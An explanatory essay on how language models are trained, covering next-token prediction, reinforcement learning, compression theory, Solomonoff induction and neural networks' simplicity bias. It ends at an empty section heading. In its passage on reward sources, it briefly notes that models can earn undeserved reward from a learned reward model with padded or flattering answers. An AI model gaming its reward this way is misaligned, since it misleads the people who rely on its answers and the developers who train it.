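# Next-token prediction and reinforcement learning as training objectives for general intelligence, and whether the order of pretraining data matters

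## The two training objectives and the questions about them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Developers first train it to predict existing text, piece by piece, over trillions of words. Later they have it attempt tasks and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about how much of the resulting ability comes from each kind of training and whether prediction alone could have produced it. They also disagree about whether the order of the training text matters.

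### Predicting the next token

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a university institute built six open models. The five larger models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, and the smallest has one of 64,256. A smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens.

At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sequence. For three tokens:

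p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

This is an exact identity of probability theory, so a model that got every next-token probability right would also get the probability of every whole text right. To write, the model samples a token according to its probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually occurred, so better predictions have lower loss. If the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the model gives the next token, "mat", a probability of 1/2, the loss is −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. At 1/4 it is 2 bits, and at 1/100 about 6.6. A model with no knowledge, spreading its probability evenly over K2-Horizon's larger vocabulary, would have a loss of about 17.9 bits on every token. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the losses on the tokens add up to the loss on the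 whole text, which is nearly the length to which the model could compress that text. Training computes the loss on a large batch of tokens, changes the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no text to imitate. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, and the model samples four answers from its own probabilities. Three attempts end in 398 and one in 408. A program compares each final number with the correct one and returns a reward, a number that rates the attempt. The attempt that ended in 408 gets 1 and the others get 0. The training algorithm then changes the parameters to make the tokens of the successful attempt more probable after that prompt and, in many versions, the tokens of the failed attempts less probable, and the model samples again.

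Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, describe reinforcement learning as guess-and-check. They point out that its loss is next-token prediction on the model's own guesses, with each guess weighted by its reward. The two objectives are therefore more similar than their names suggest, but they differ in where the tokens come from and how much each sequence counts.

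In RL, the model is called a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Attempts sampled from the current policy are *on-policy* data. They go out of date quickly because every update changes the policy.

In an attempt, a model usually writes a chain of thought, intermediate text in which it works towards the answer, before giving the answer. The checking program often checks only the answer, and when it does, nobody has to specify what good intermediate text looks like.

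The reward can come from several sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this part of training, warns that because the source of the reward is itself a model, padded or flattering answers can get rewards they don't deserve. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the second model with a program that checks a final answer or runs a set of tests. This removes one way to get an undeserved reward, but it works only where a program can do the checking.

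A pretraining corpus can contain a proof that the model would not have found in a million samples, and next-token prediction gets a training signal from every token of it. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, which can include a solution that nobody has written down. But if all the attempts at a problem fail, a pass-or-fail reward gives nothing to reinforce.

However, a fixed corpus can now include text written by other models. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text used for OpenAI's current flagship at more than 10 trillion tokens and lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated some of its training data. If RL shaped those older models, some of its effects may reach the new model through next-token prediction on their text. The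 corpus is still fixed in the sense that matters here, because the model in training did not write it, but the contrast with RL is less clear than it was a few years ago.

### The stages of a training run

A current model is trained in three stages. The first, *pretraining*, uses broad data and takes most of the computation. In this stage, the largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, started untrained and predicted 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, in sequences of about 8,000 tokens.

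*Mid-training* keeps the same objective and changes the data. K2-Horizon's mid-training used about 1.9 trillion further tokens of more carefully curated material: long documents, reasoning, code, and records of models carrying out tasks with tools. The team also lengthened the sequences over four steps, to about 512,000 tokens. The model at this point is still a base model, meaning one that has not yet gone through post-training, but it may have learned more than how to continue ordinary documents. The K2-Horizon flagship had already trained on instruction-following data and on tool-use records in the team's chat format.

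*Post-training* covers what follows. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction on demonstrations of the desired behaviour, with RL, but recipes differ. The K2 Team ran RL first, on five separate copies of its flagship model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including knowing when to abstain). It then merged their parameters into one model and fine-tuned that on demonstrations. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fine-tunes first. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its expert models for each domain go through fine-tuning and then RL. A single model then learns from all of them by on-policy distillation, in which it is trained to match their probabilities on text that it has sampled itself. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes fine-tuning, RL and distillation, in that order, as the standard paradigm,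 and credits essentially all of that release's gains to better tasks and environments, with the algorithms unchanged.

The learning rate, which applies in every stage, is the multiplier that sets how far each update moves the parameters. Its schedule normally has a short warm-up, a long stretch at or near the peak, and a decline. For the K2-Horizon flagship, the rate started at a ten-thousandth of its peak, climbed to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ over 4,500 updates, and stayed there for the rest of pretraining, apart from a brief second warm-up when the team changed the data mix. The team then averaged the last few saved copies of the model, which has an effect similar to lowering the learning rate. In the first part of mid-training, the rate itself fell linearly to a tenth of its peak. The smallest model followed the other common pattern, a cosine curve that falls to 10% of the peak by the end of pretraining.

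So K2-Horizon's most carefully chosen data arrived just as the updates were shrinking. Any test of whether showing good data late helps has to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the smaller updates.

### Which stage supplies what

The documents that accompany leading models show that both objectives are in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company trains its reasoning models with RL, which teaches them to produce a long chain of thought before answering. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes pretraining followed by post-training and fine-tuning, and the company's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists prompts and preference data used during RL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for an earlier system, also includes RL data in post-training.

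No frontier model was trained by prediction alone, so none can settle whether prediction alone yields general intelligence. A more tractable question is which training stage supplies which ability. Developers' announcements do little to answer it. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pretraining, RL and alignment work in a single sentence and does not separate their contributions.

It is also hard to tell from outside what RL adds to a model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) argue in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that the contents of a web-scale corpus are largely unknown, so a skill that appears after RL may already have been in the base model. They therefore trained models of 100 million parameters on synthetic arithmetic problems, where they controlled exactly what each stage contained. Much of the best evidence on these questions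 comes from experiments of this kind, but the results may not carry over to models thousands of times larger.

### General intelligence, and three senses of "suffice"

General intelligence here means competence across many tasks, including new ones that the training did not cover. Not everyone in the dispute would accept this working definition, which makes general intelligence a matter of degree. Transformer's article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* covers researchers who have left the large laboratories and whose objections differ widely. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that scaling language models will not reach human level, and wants systems that learn abstract models of how the world behaves. David Silver, who led RL research at DeepMind, wants systems that learn from their own experience without imitating human data. Yuan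 Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, doubts that language models can produce truly new ideas on their own.

Efficiency is another criterion, but it can refer either to how much experience a system needs in training or to how efficiently a trained system learns something new. The Transformer article's author needed about 50 hours of supervised practice to drive, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. That comparison concerns training. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on unfamiliar interactive environments, praised GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's launch page for how efficiently it learns to solve them, but he was describing a model that had already been trained. A system can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other, so people who disagree about whether language models "learn efficiently" are sometimes talking about different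 things.

"Could suffice" hides a similar ambiguity. It can mean at least three things:

- *In principle*: with unlimited data and computation, prediction would produce the ability.
- *In practice*: it would do so with amounts of data and computation that somebody could actually obtain.
- *More cheaply*: it would do so at lower cost than the alternative, such as prediction followed by RL.

In an experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues, next-token prediction looked sufficient in principle but was not sufficient in practice on 50-bit inputs. The task was parity, which means outputting the product of a row of bits, each +1 or −1. Some training sequences gave the answer immediately, and others worked through the running products first. With 50 bits, and worked sequences making up a quarter of the data, small transformers trained only on prediction still answered at chance level after about 12.8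 million sequences when they chose the most likely token at each step. Even a shallow transformer can represent parity, so size was not the obstacle, and prediction did eventually succeed with 11 or 12 bits. When the researchers switched to RL after enough pretraining, accuracy rose from chance to 100% within a small fraction of the samples already used, which also answers the question about training efficiency for this task.

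In this setting, the model learned the worked procedure from prediction, and RL made it use that procedure regularly, so reward alone does not explain the result. When worked sequences made up three quarters of the data, the model learned the task quickly from prediction alone; the threshold was near one third. RL could also fail if it started too early in pretraining. Whether an objective suffices in practice therefore depends on what the corpus contains, and claims that leave out the corpus are hard to assess.

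The in-principle claim is the easiest of the three to defend but the least useful for planning a training run, because laboratories have to choose based on cost. Still, many people have this claim in mind when they argue over whether a next-token predictor could "really" be intelligent.

### Two kinds of order

"The order of the training data" also has two meanings. *Token order* is the order in which the model predicts the parts of a single sequence. The usual choice is front to back, but the identity above holds for any order, so p(x₁, x₂) also equals p(x₂) × p(x₁ | x₂). The choice would make no difference for a perfect predictor, but it may for a real network, because one direction can be much harder to compute. For example, recovering two large primes from their product is much harder than multiplying them.

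*Example order* is the order in which a model is trained on whole examples, such as which documents come in the first week and which in the last. This order may affect the result because training moves in small steps from wherever the previous batch left the parameters, and the step size changes along the way. A procedure that found the best possible fit to the entire dataset would give the same result in any order. The division into pretraining and mid-training is already a coarse example order, and a curriculum, usually from easy to hard, is a finer one. In RL, developers choose the order of the prompts, but the model's attempts depend on how training has already changed the policy.

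These distinctions leave the following questions.

- Does predicting text well enough require general ability, and if so, in which of the three senses?
- When many patterns fit the same sequences, which do neural networks tend to find, and how does limited computation or the direction of prediction change that?
- Are there tasks on which next-token training reliably learns the wrong thing?
- What does reward add: new abilities, or more dependable use of those the base model already had? Could it replace pretraining, or work inside it?
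- With the same examples and the same amount of computation, does a different example order produce a different model, and why do developers keep their best data for late in the run?

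## Prediction as compression

Lossless compression shortens a file so that a program can still recover the original exactly. It gives probable texts short codes and improbable texts long ones, so a good compressor needs good probabilities. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, converts a language model's probabilities into a code whose length almost equals the model's log loss on the text.

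### Encoding three tokens

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model, predicting each token from the ones before it, gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it once per token.

1. It divides the interval among all the tokens in the vocabulary, in proportion to their probabilities. The actual first token gets half. Say this is the lower half, from 0 to 1/2.
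2. It divides that half according to the model's probabilities for the second position. The actual token gets a quarter of it. If this is the second quarter, the interval is now 1/8 to 1/4.
3. The third token gets an eighth of what is left. If this is the sixth eighth, the interval is 13/64 to 14/64.

The final interval has a width of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64. Six binary digits, 001101, are enough to identify it, because every binary fraction that starts with 0.001101 lies inside it. The digits divide by token into 0, 01 and 101, whose lengths of one, two and three bits equal the three log losses.

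A receiver decodes the text by running the same model. The encoded number lies in the lower half, so the first token must be the one assigned to that half. The receiver appends that token to the text, computes the next set of probabilities, and repeats the process. A next-token predictor is suitable for this because each step requires only the tokens already decoded.

Real probabilities are rarely powers of 1/2, but the code for the whole text is still at most about one bit longer than the total log loss (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, *Language Modeling Is Compression*, 2023). A worse model that gave each of the three tokens a probability of 1/8 would need nine bits, where the better model needed six.

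Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can have an average length below the entropy of the source, which is the average log loss of a predictor that has the true probabilities. If a coin lands heads three times in four, the entropy is about 0.81 bits per toss. A model that gives heads and tails equal probability uses 1 bit per toss, about 0.19 bits more than the minimum, because its probabilities are wrong. Training by next-token prediction reduces this excess.

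Conversely, any compressor can be used as a predictor. If appending a symbol lengthens the compressed file by ℓ bits, the predictor assigns that symbol a probability of 2 to the power −ℓ. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, an ordinary file compressor, in this way to fill in the missing halves of image rows, and the results were mostly noise. They also warn that good compression does not guarantee good generated samples, because small errors accumulate when a model continues from its own output.

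### Counting the size of the model

So far we have assumed that the receiver already has the model, so the compressed size has not included it. This is a significant omission when the model is larger than the file. In a *two-part code*, the sender transmits the model first, then the data encoded with the model, and both count toward the total size.

Total length = length of the model + log loss of the data given the model

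This total is the description length of the data. Minimising it formalises Occam's razor, since a more complicated model is chosen only if it shortens the encoding of the data by at least as much as it adds to the description of the model.

Large networks compress data poorly when their parameters count toward the compressed size. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size. But the parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so counting them makes the compressed file about 140 times as large as the original. A transformer with only 3.2 million parameters reached 17.7% with its parameters counted, compared with 32.3% for gzip, although the transformer had trained on the first tenth of the same text.

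One answer is to compress more data. A trained model is small compared with its corpus. The K2-Horizon flagship's 375 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 6 trillion bits, or about 0.4 bits for each of its 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens.

The *prequential code* (from "predictive" and "sequential") avoids sending the parameters. Sender and receiver start with the same short training program, including the same random seed, so they have identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text with the untrained network, which takes many bits. Both sides then train on that batch and end up with identical, slightly better networks. The sender encodes the second batch with the improved network, both train again, and they repeat this until the end of the corpus.

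Total length = length of the training program + log loss on each batch before training on it

The receiver ends up with all the data and a fully trained network, although the sender never transmitted any parameters. Even a huge network can have a short description this way, because the receiver can compute its parameters from a short program and data it already has. The data takes more bits to encode early in training, when the loss is high. If each batch is new, the code length of the data is the area under the training loss curve. A network that learns faster therefore encodes the data in fewer bits, even if it ends at the same loss as a slower one.

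To read a file compressed with prequential coding, the receiver must repeat the whole training run. Delétang and colleagues used the two-part count for that reason, though they noted that prequential coding compresses better with very large networks. Prequential coding is impractical for archiving, but it seems the fairer way to measure compression by large models, because a raw parameter count exaggerates how much information they contain.

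### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For a million digits alternating between 0 and 1, that program is very short, since it only has to print "01" half a million times. For a million coin tosses, it is almost certainly not much shorter than the list of results.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language, but changing the language changes it by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter that runs programs from one language in the other. A more serious problem is that no algorithm can compute it for every string. To know that no shorter program prints the string, one would have to know which of the shorter programs ever halt, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. A real compressor gives only an upper bound on the string's complexity.

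Ray Solomonoff's proposal of 1964 turns program length into a method of prediction. It does not bet on the shortest program alone. It uses every predictor that anyone could program, and gives a predictor q whose program is ℓ(q) bits long a starting weight of 2 to the power −ℓ(q):

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × q(x), summed over all predictors q

Here q(x) is the probability that q assigns to the sequence x, and S(x) is the probability that the mixture assigns to it. The mixture's predicted probability for a given next symbol is S of the sequence with that symbol added, divided by S of the sequence so far.

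A mixture of two predictors shows the mechanism. The first is a 1-bit program that treats every digit as a fair coin toss, with weight 1/2. The second is a 3-bit program that always predicts 1 with certainty, with weight 1/8. Before any data, the mixture gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.6. After four 1s in a row, the coin-toss program's weight falls to 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32, while the other program's stays at 1/8. The longer program now has more weight because it fits the data better, and the probability of another 1 rises to 0.9.

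The guarantee follows in two lines. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every predictor q:

S(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × q(x)

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The left side of the second line is the mixture's total log loss. It exceeds the total loss of any programmable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program, however long the sequence is. In the example, the mixture's total loss on an endless run of 1s stays below 3 bits.

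Suppose the data come from a computable source, meaning some program can calculate its true probabilities. If that program is 10,000 bits long, the mixture's total loss exceeds the loss from predicting with the true probabilities by at most 10,000 bits. Over a trillion tokens, that averages at most a hundred-millionth of a bit per token. The mixture's predictions also converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 under the source.

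This result means that a learner with no knowledge of the subject and no reward, judged only by log loss, would eventually predict any computable source about as well as possible. It gives a precise meaning to the claim that training on prediction is enough "in principle", at least for learning to predict. The step from prediction to intelligence needs a separate argument, which comes later.

But nobody can run the method, because it is not computable in the usual sense, even with unlimited time. The constant also depends on the reference machine, which is the programming language used to measure program length. A reference machine can be designed to give any chosen computable predictor a very short program and a sensible predictor a very long one.

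Finding a short description is hard even when the objective favours it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan et al., 2025) proved that there are two-part codes for transformers whose minimum total length approaches the Kolmogorov ideal as the networks grow. The paper then tested a trainable version on an algorithmic task. The objective favoured a simple, hand-built solution that generalised well, but standard training from random parameters did not find it.

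### Is a universal predictor possible?

The philosopher of science Tom Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that Solomonoff's method is not even a universal prediction method, though its admirers sometimes describe it as a solution to the philosophical problem of induction. He holds that a universal prediction method should succeed on every computable pattern and should itself be computable, since a method that can't be computed is hardly a method.

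An argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963 shows that no computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any computable predictor of binary digits, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down a digit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor has a loss of at least one bit on every digit, but a program that contains the predictor and this rule gets every digit right.

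The same trick works on a language model. If we always append the token the model rates least likely, its loss on each of those tokens will be at least as high as that of a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

The mathematician Leonid Levin's later version of Solomonoff's theory relaxes the second condition, computability, to avoid this problem. It admits probabilities that a program can only approximate from below, with each revision moving closer to the true value. This larger class does contain a mixture of all its members. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and as both approximations rise, their ratio can rise or fall. The approximate predictions eventually converge, but no one can tell at any stage whether the next revision will be better or worse. Sterkenburg therefore concludes that the predictor fails even the weaker form of the computability condition.

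He is also sceptical of the link to Occam's razor. The proof above holds as long as every predictor has some positive weight, even if simple predictors don't have more weight than complex ones.

Defenders can reply that Solomonoff induction is an ideal that can guide people even if they never reach it. Solomonoff called it a kind of "gold standard". Limiting the number of steps each program may run makes an approximation computable, and raising the limit brings the approximation closer to the ideal. On this view, machine learning gradually approaches Solomonoff's predictor as it scales up.

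Sterkenburg replies that this description fits any computable predictor, however bad, because one can always choose a reference machine and a limit that make it count as an approximation. Every actual approximation also loses the property that made the ideal attractive, its success on all computable patterns.

A defender could fix the reference machine in advance, for example by choosing an ordinary programming language. An interpreter between two such languages is tiny compared with trillions of tokens, so the choice would barely affect the total loss. This seems a fair answer to the objection about the choice of machine when the dataset is very large. It doesn't address computability, and Sterkenburg would say that choosing a "natural" machine is just choosing an inductive bias. His objection to the word "universal" seems right. But the inequality still holds for any mixture, including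 one that a computer can run. The mixture's total loss exceeds that of any member by at most minus the logarithm of that member's weight. How well a real learner predicts therefore depends heavily on which patterns it favours, and how strongly neural networks favour simple ones is an empirical question.

### Compression and benchmark scores

The theory raises the question of whether models that compress better are also more capable. The best-known evidence, now old, comes from Delétang and colleagues, who tested language models trained mainly on text on one-gigabyte sets of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The models processed 2,048 bytes at a time, while the conventional compressors processed each file whole. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size, excluding the size of the model.

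| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 (general-purpose) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2M parameters, Wikipedia only | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives better figures for Chinchilla than its table does, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, but by either set of figures Chinchilla beat formats designed for those kinds of data. The small transformer trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the image and audio files. Since Chinchilla's parameters did not change during the test, it must have picked up the statistics of pixels and sound from the 2,048 bytes in its context. That is a real sign of generality, although the baselines were weak. PNG on images and FLAC on audio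 both did slightly worse than LZMA2, a general-purpose file compressor.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared compression with other abilities, which Delétang and colleagues did not do. It used 31 open models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. It measured how many bits each model needed per character of web pages, code and mathematics papers, all recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. Models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher. The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line, and it was around −0.95 within each of the three areas.

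These correlations are very strong for such noisy tests, but they weakened considerably when the text did not match the task, for example when the researchers compared compression of code with scores on general knowledge. The researchers left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models had apparently trained on benchmark problems, and they did score higher than their compression predicted. The overall figure is based on at most 19 of the 31 models, because only 19 were general-purpose models that took all the tests.

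In 2025, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues repeated the coding comparison with newer code models in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and found no clear correlation between compression and score. They suspected the tests were the problem. All three covered Python code completion, and some models lost points for badly formatted answers while others had seen instruction data in pretraining. So they added more programming languages and tasks such as repairing and explaining code, and briefly trained every model on up to 4,995 examples in the right format. They then found a correlation of −0.956 between the number of bits a model needed to compress code and the logarithm of its score. On this curve, the same saving in bits goes with a larger gain in score for models that already compress well. They suggest that the earlier straight line was one end of the curve. That is plausible,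 but they chose the logarithm after comparing fits, so a new set of models would be a better test.

"Compression" can also refer to compression of a model's internal representations, which is different from code length. *Compression Hacking* (2025) reports that one measure of it correlated with capability at 0.83 or more within model families, but at only 0.445 across architectures. Its correlation with model size was 0.935. Larger models with better data tend to improve at everything together, so the correlations in all these studies cannot show that better compression caused the higher scores.

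Language models perform lossy compression, keeping some information about their input and discarding the rest. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the information a model keeps is useful for predicting what follows. Across six families of open models, this measure correlated with benchmark performance, including scores for mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not with scores for following instructions.

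### After post-training

Huang and colleagues tested only base models because they considered fine-tuned models no longer general-purpose compressors. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) measured text compression in 56 open models and found that post-training made compression of plain text worse, and more so in the latest models.

Post-training makes a model worse at compressing ordinary web text because it moves probability towards the kind of answer developers want, and most web text is not like that. If a base model gives the next word of a rambling forum post a probability of 1/20 and the tuned model gives it 1/100, the tuned model needs 2.3 more bits to encode that word. The tuned model may still be much better at mathematics. When post-training raises benchmark scores, capability therefore improves while compression gets worse, so it would be a mistake to rank base and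 tuned models together by compression.

There may still be a weaker relationship, in which the base model's loss predicts how good the model will be after tuning. Yuan and colleagues argue that there is, and Huang and colleagues cite early evidence from mathematics, limited to Meta's LLaMA models. The relationship is more likely to hold when the models go through similar post-training. The five specialised copies of the K2-Horizon flagship all started RL with the same base loss, so base loss cannot explain any difference between them.

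## Which patterns neural networks prefer in sequences

The sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if each number doubles, with 7 if the gaps grow by one, and with 1 if the three numbers repeat. Each rule fits the data perfectly, so all three have the same log loss on the data so far. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one of them. A network's "preferences" are its tendencies to give some continuations more probability than others, and to end training at some solutions more often than at others that fit equally well.

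Neural networks tend to favour simple patterns, which is known as *simplicity bias*. Simplicity can be measured in many ways. Solomonoff induction measures it by program length, and the preferences of real networks match that measure on some patterns but differ greatly from it on others.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a task gives each of the eight possible three-bit strings a label of 0 or 1, and a learner has seen six of the labels. The other two labels can be 00, 01, 10 or 11. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right in one of these cases, one right in two cases and neither right in the last, so on average it gets half right. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner is right on 50% of the examples it has not seen, averaged over all possible binary labellings.

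Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that the theorem is not a reason to design a special learner for each kind of problem, although people often cite it as one. The theorem averages over all possible labellings with equal weight, and nearly all of them are noise. At most about one bit string in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string itself. No learner can beat chance on noise, so the average is a poor guide to performance on structured data.

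Real data have structure. Goldblum and colleagues trained small networks on standard classification datasets and used them to encode the labels. On most of the datasets, the encoded labels, the compressed network and the code to run it together took up much less space than the raw labels. They also turned tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. Convolutional networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, but the neighbouring pixels in these images were not. The networks still generalised, and a guaranteed upper limit on their error, calculated from how far each trained network could be compressed, was close to their actual error.

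Sterkenburg argues that every computable learner has restrictive assumptions that fail on some data. Goldblum and colleagues can accept this, because they claim that the assumptions of neural networks happen to suit the data people have. That claim is empirical, and whether it holds depends on what those assumptions are.

### GPT-3 and untrained language models

Goldblum and colleagues tested language models on sequences of known complexity, which they generated from small expressions built from addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest encoded expression that produces it. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this can be computed, because they could list every expression up to a certain size. The probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language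 model, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the complexity rose, much as Solomonoff's weights do. The version with 175 billion parameters assigned simple sequences more probability than the smallest version did.

GPT-3 could have learned this from its training text, which must contain plenty of simple number sequences, so the researchers also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters. They drew new parameters for each sequence of ten binary symbols. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. The untrained models produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and trained GPT-2 models had an even stronger preference. The untrained models could even be used to predict the next symbol in simple sequences.

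However, repetition is one of the simplest patterns, so a preference for 0101 over noise is weak evidence of a preference for (2 + i) × i over a more complicated formula. Only the trained models were tested on the arithmetic sequences.

### What the architecture contributes

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) traced the bias to particular components of a network. They first gave random parameters to small networks that take in two numbers and output one, so that the outputs over a grid of inputs form a greyscale image. They measured the images' complexity in three ways: the amount of high-frequency detail, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate the image, and how much a Lempel–Ziv compressor, which exploits repeated stretches, could shorten it. The three measures correlated closely.

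The complexity of the functions depended heavily on the activation function, the nonlinear function applied to each neuron's output. With ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, nearly every random network computed a simple function, regardless of depth or parameter size. With tanh or sine, complexity rose steeply with both. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced complexity to near its minimum. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer, removed the effect of parameter size. Multiplying internal values together increased complexity. Network width had no effect.

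Not all neural networks have a simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues built a network from sine waves that had no bias toward any frequency, and with random parameters its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but they describe it as practically useless.

They then varied the components of an untrained GPT-2. For each variant, they drew 1,000 sets of random parameters, gave each model one random token, and took the most probable token at every step until they had 100. The standard model produced fairly compressible sequences. Replacing its activation function, GELU, with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while using tanh or sine made them more complex. Raising the scaling factor in layer normalisation also increased complexity.

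Teney and colleagues have indirect evidence about attention, the operation that combines information from different positions, because they did not vary it in GPT-2. Attention multiplies internal values together, and multiplication increased complexity in the small networks, so they infer that attention pushes transformers towards complexity and that other components push them back towards simplicity.

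### What gradient descent adds

The untrained models already have some simplicity bias, so gradient descent, which researchers have often credited for it, can't be the only source. In an earlier experiment, Chiang and colleagues sampled random parameters, without using gradients, until they found networks that fitted the training data. These networks also generalised. Teney and colleagues' explanation is that complex functions that fit the data occupy so little of parameter space that random sampling almost never finds them. When they repeated the experiment with their unbiased sine-wave network, the resulting networks no longer generalised well.

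The architecture's preference also affects what a network learns in training. In one task, networks received several integers between 0 and 15 and had to learn a yes-or-no rule based on their sum modulo M. A ReLU network solved the task with M = 10. With M = 7 or 4, where the answer changes more often as the sum grows, it fitted its training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions, tuned towards higher complexity, solved all three versions.

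A strong simplicity bias can also lead a network to the wrong pattern. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images in which both a handwritten digit and a coloured band indicated the answer. Networks with the strongest bias towards simplicity relied on the colour. Networks recognised the digit best at an intermediate level of complexity.

Gradient descent seems to affect the order in which a network learns. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that networks trained this way learn functions of increasing complexity, starting with a linear one. Gradient descent can also reach complex functions that random sampling would almost never find. So the architecture makes simple solutions common, and training tends to reach them first but can move on to more complex ones if the data require it. Teney and colleagues leave open how the two effects interact,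 and most of their networks were small.

### Fewer layers or fewer rules

Each layer of a transformer performs one round of computation, so a short program that takes many steps needs many layers. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) created a programming language and a compiler that turns its programs into transformer parameters. This let them compare trained transformers with programs whose workings they knew exactly. They looked at several ways to compute parity, meaning whether a row of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s.

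The *sequential* program moves along the row, one position per layer, and flips a stored bit at each 1. It needs only 7 rules, and the version that uses relative positions works for any length, given enough layers. The *counting* program counts all the 1s in a single layer and looks up whether the count is odd or even. It needs 31 rules because the lookup has to cover each possible count, and it fails on any count that the rules leave out.

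Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on rows of up to 20 bits and tested them on rows of 21 to 40. A transformer that had learned the sequential program with relative positions should handle all of these if it has enough layers. One that had learned the counting program should handle longer rows but fail when a row has more 1s than any row in training. All the variants trained in the usual way, on inputs and answers alone, failed in the way expected of the counting program.

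A transformer could implement the sequential solution, but ordinary training did not produce it. When the researchers compiled the attention parameters and trained the rest of the network to reproduce the program's intermediate states, the network generalised to all the test lengths.

They found something similar on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Their hand-written program solves every example but needs up to 512 layers for the longest. Models trained in the ordinary way generalised poorly, even with 256 encoder layers and 256 decoder layers, and adding layers didn't help.

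A network that fails in the same places as a program does not prove that both run the same algorithm, and the number of rules depends on how ALTA defines a rule. Still, if networks preferred shorter programs, we would expect them to learn the 7-rule solution at least sometimes. Shaw and colleagues suggest that in these tasks, the number of layers a program needs is a better predictor of which solution a network learns.

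### Why parity is hard to learn

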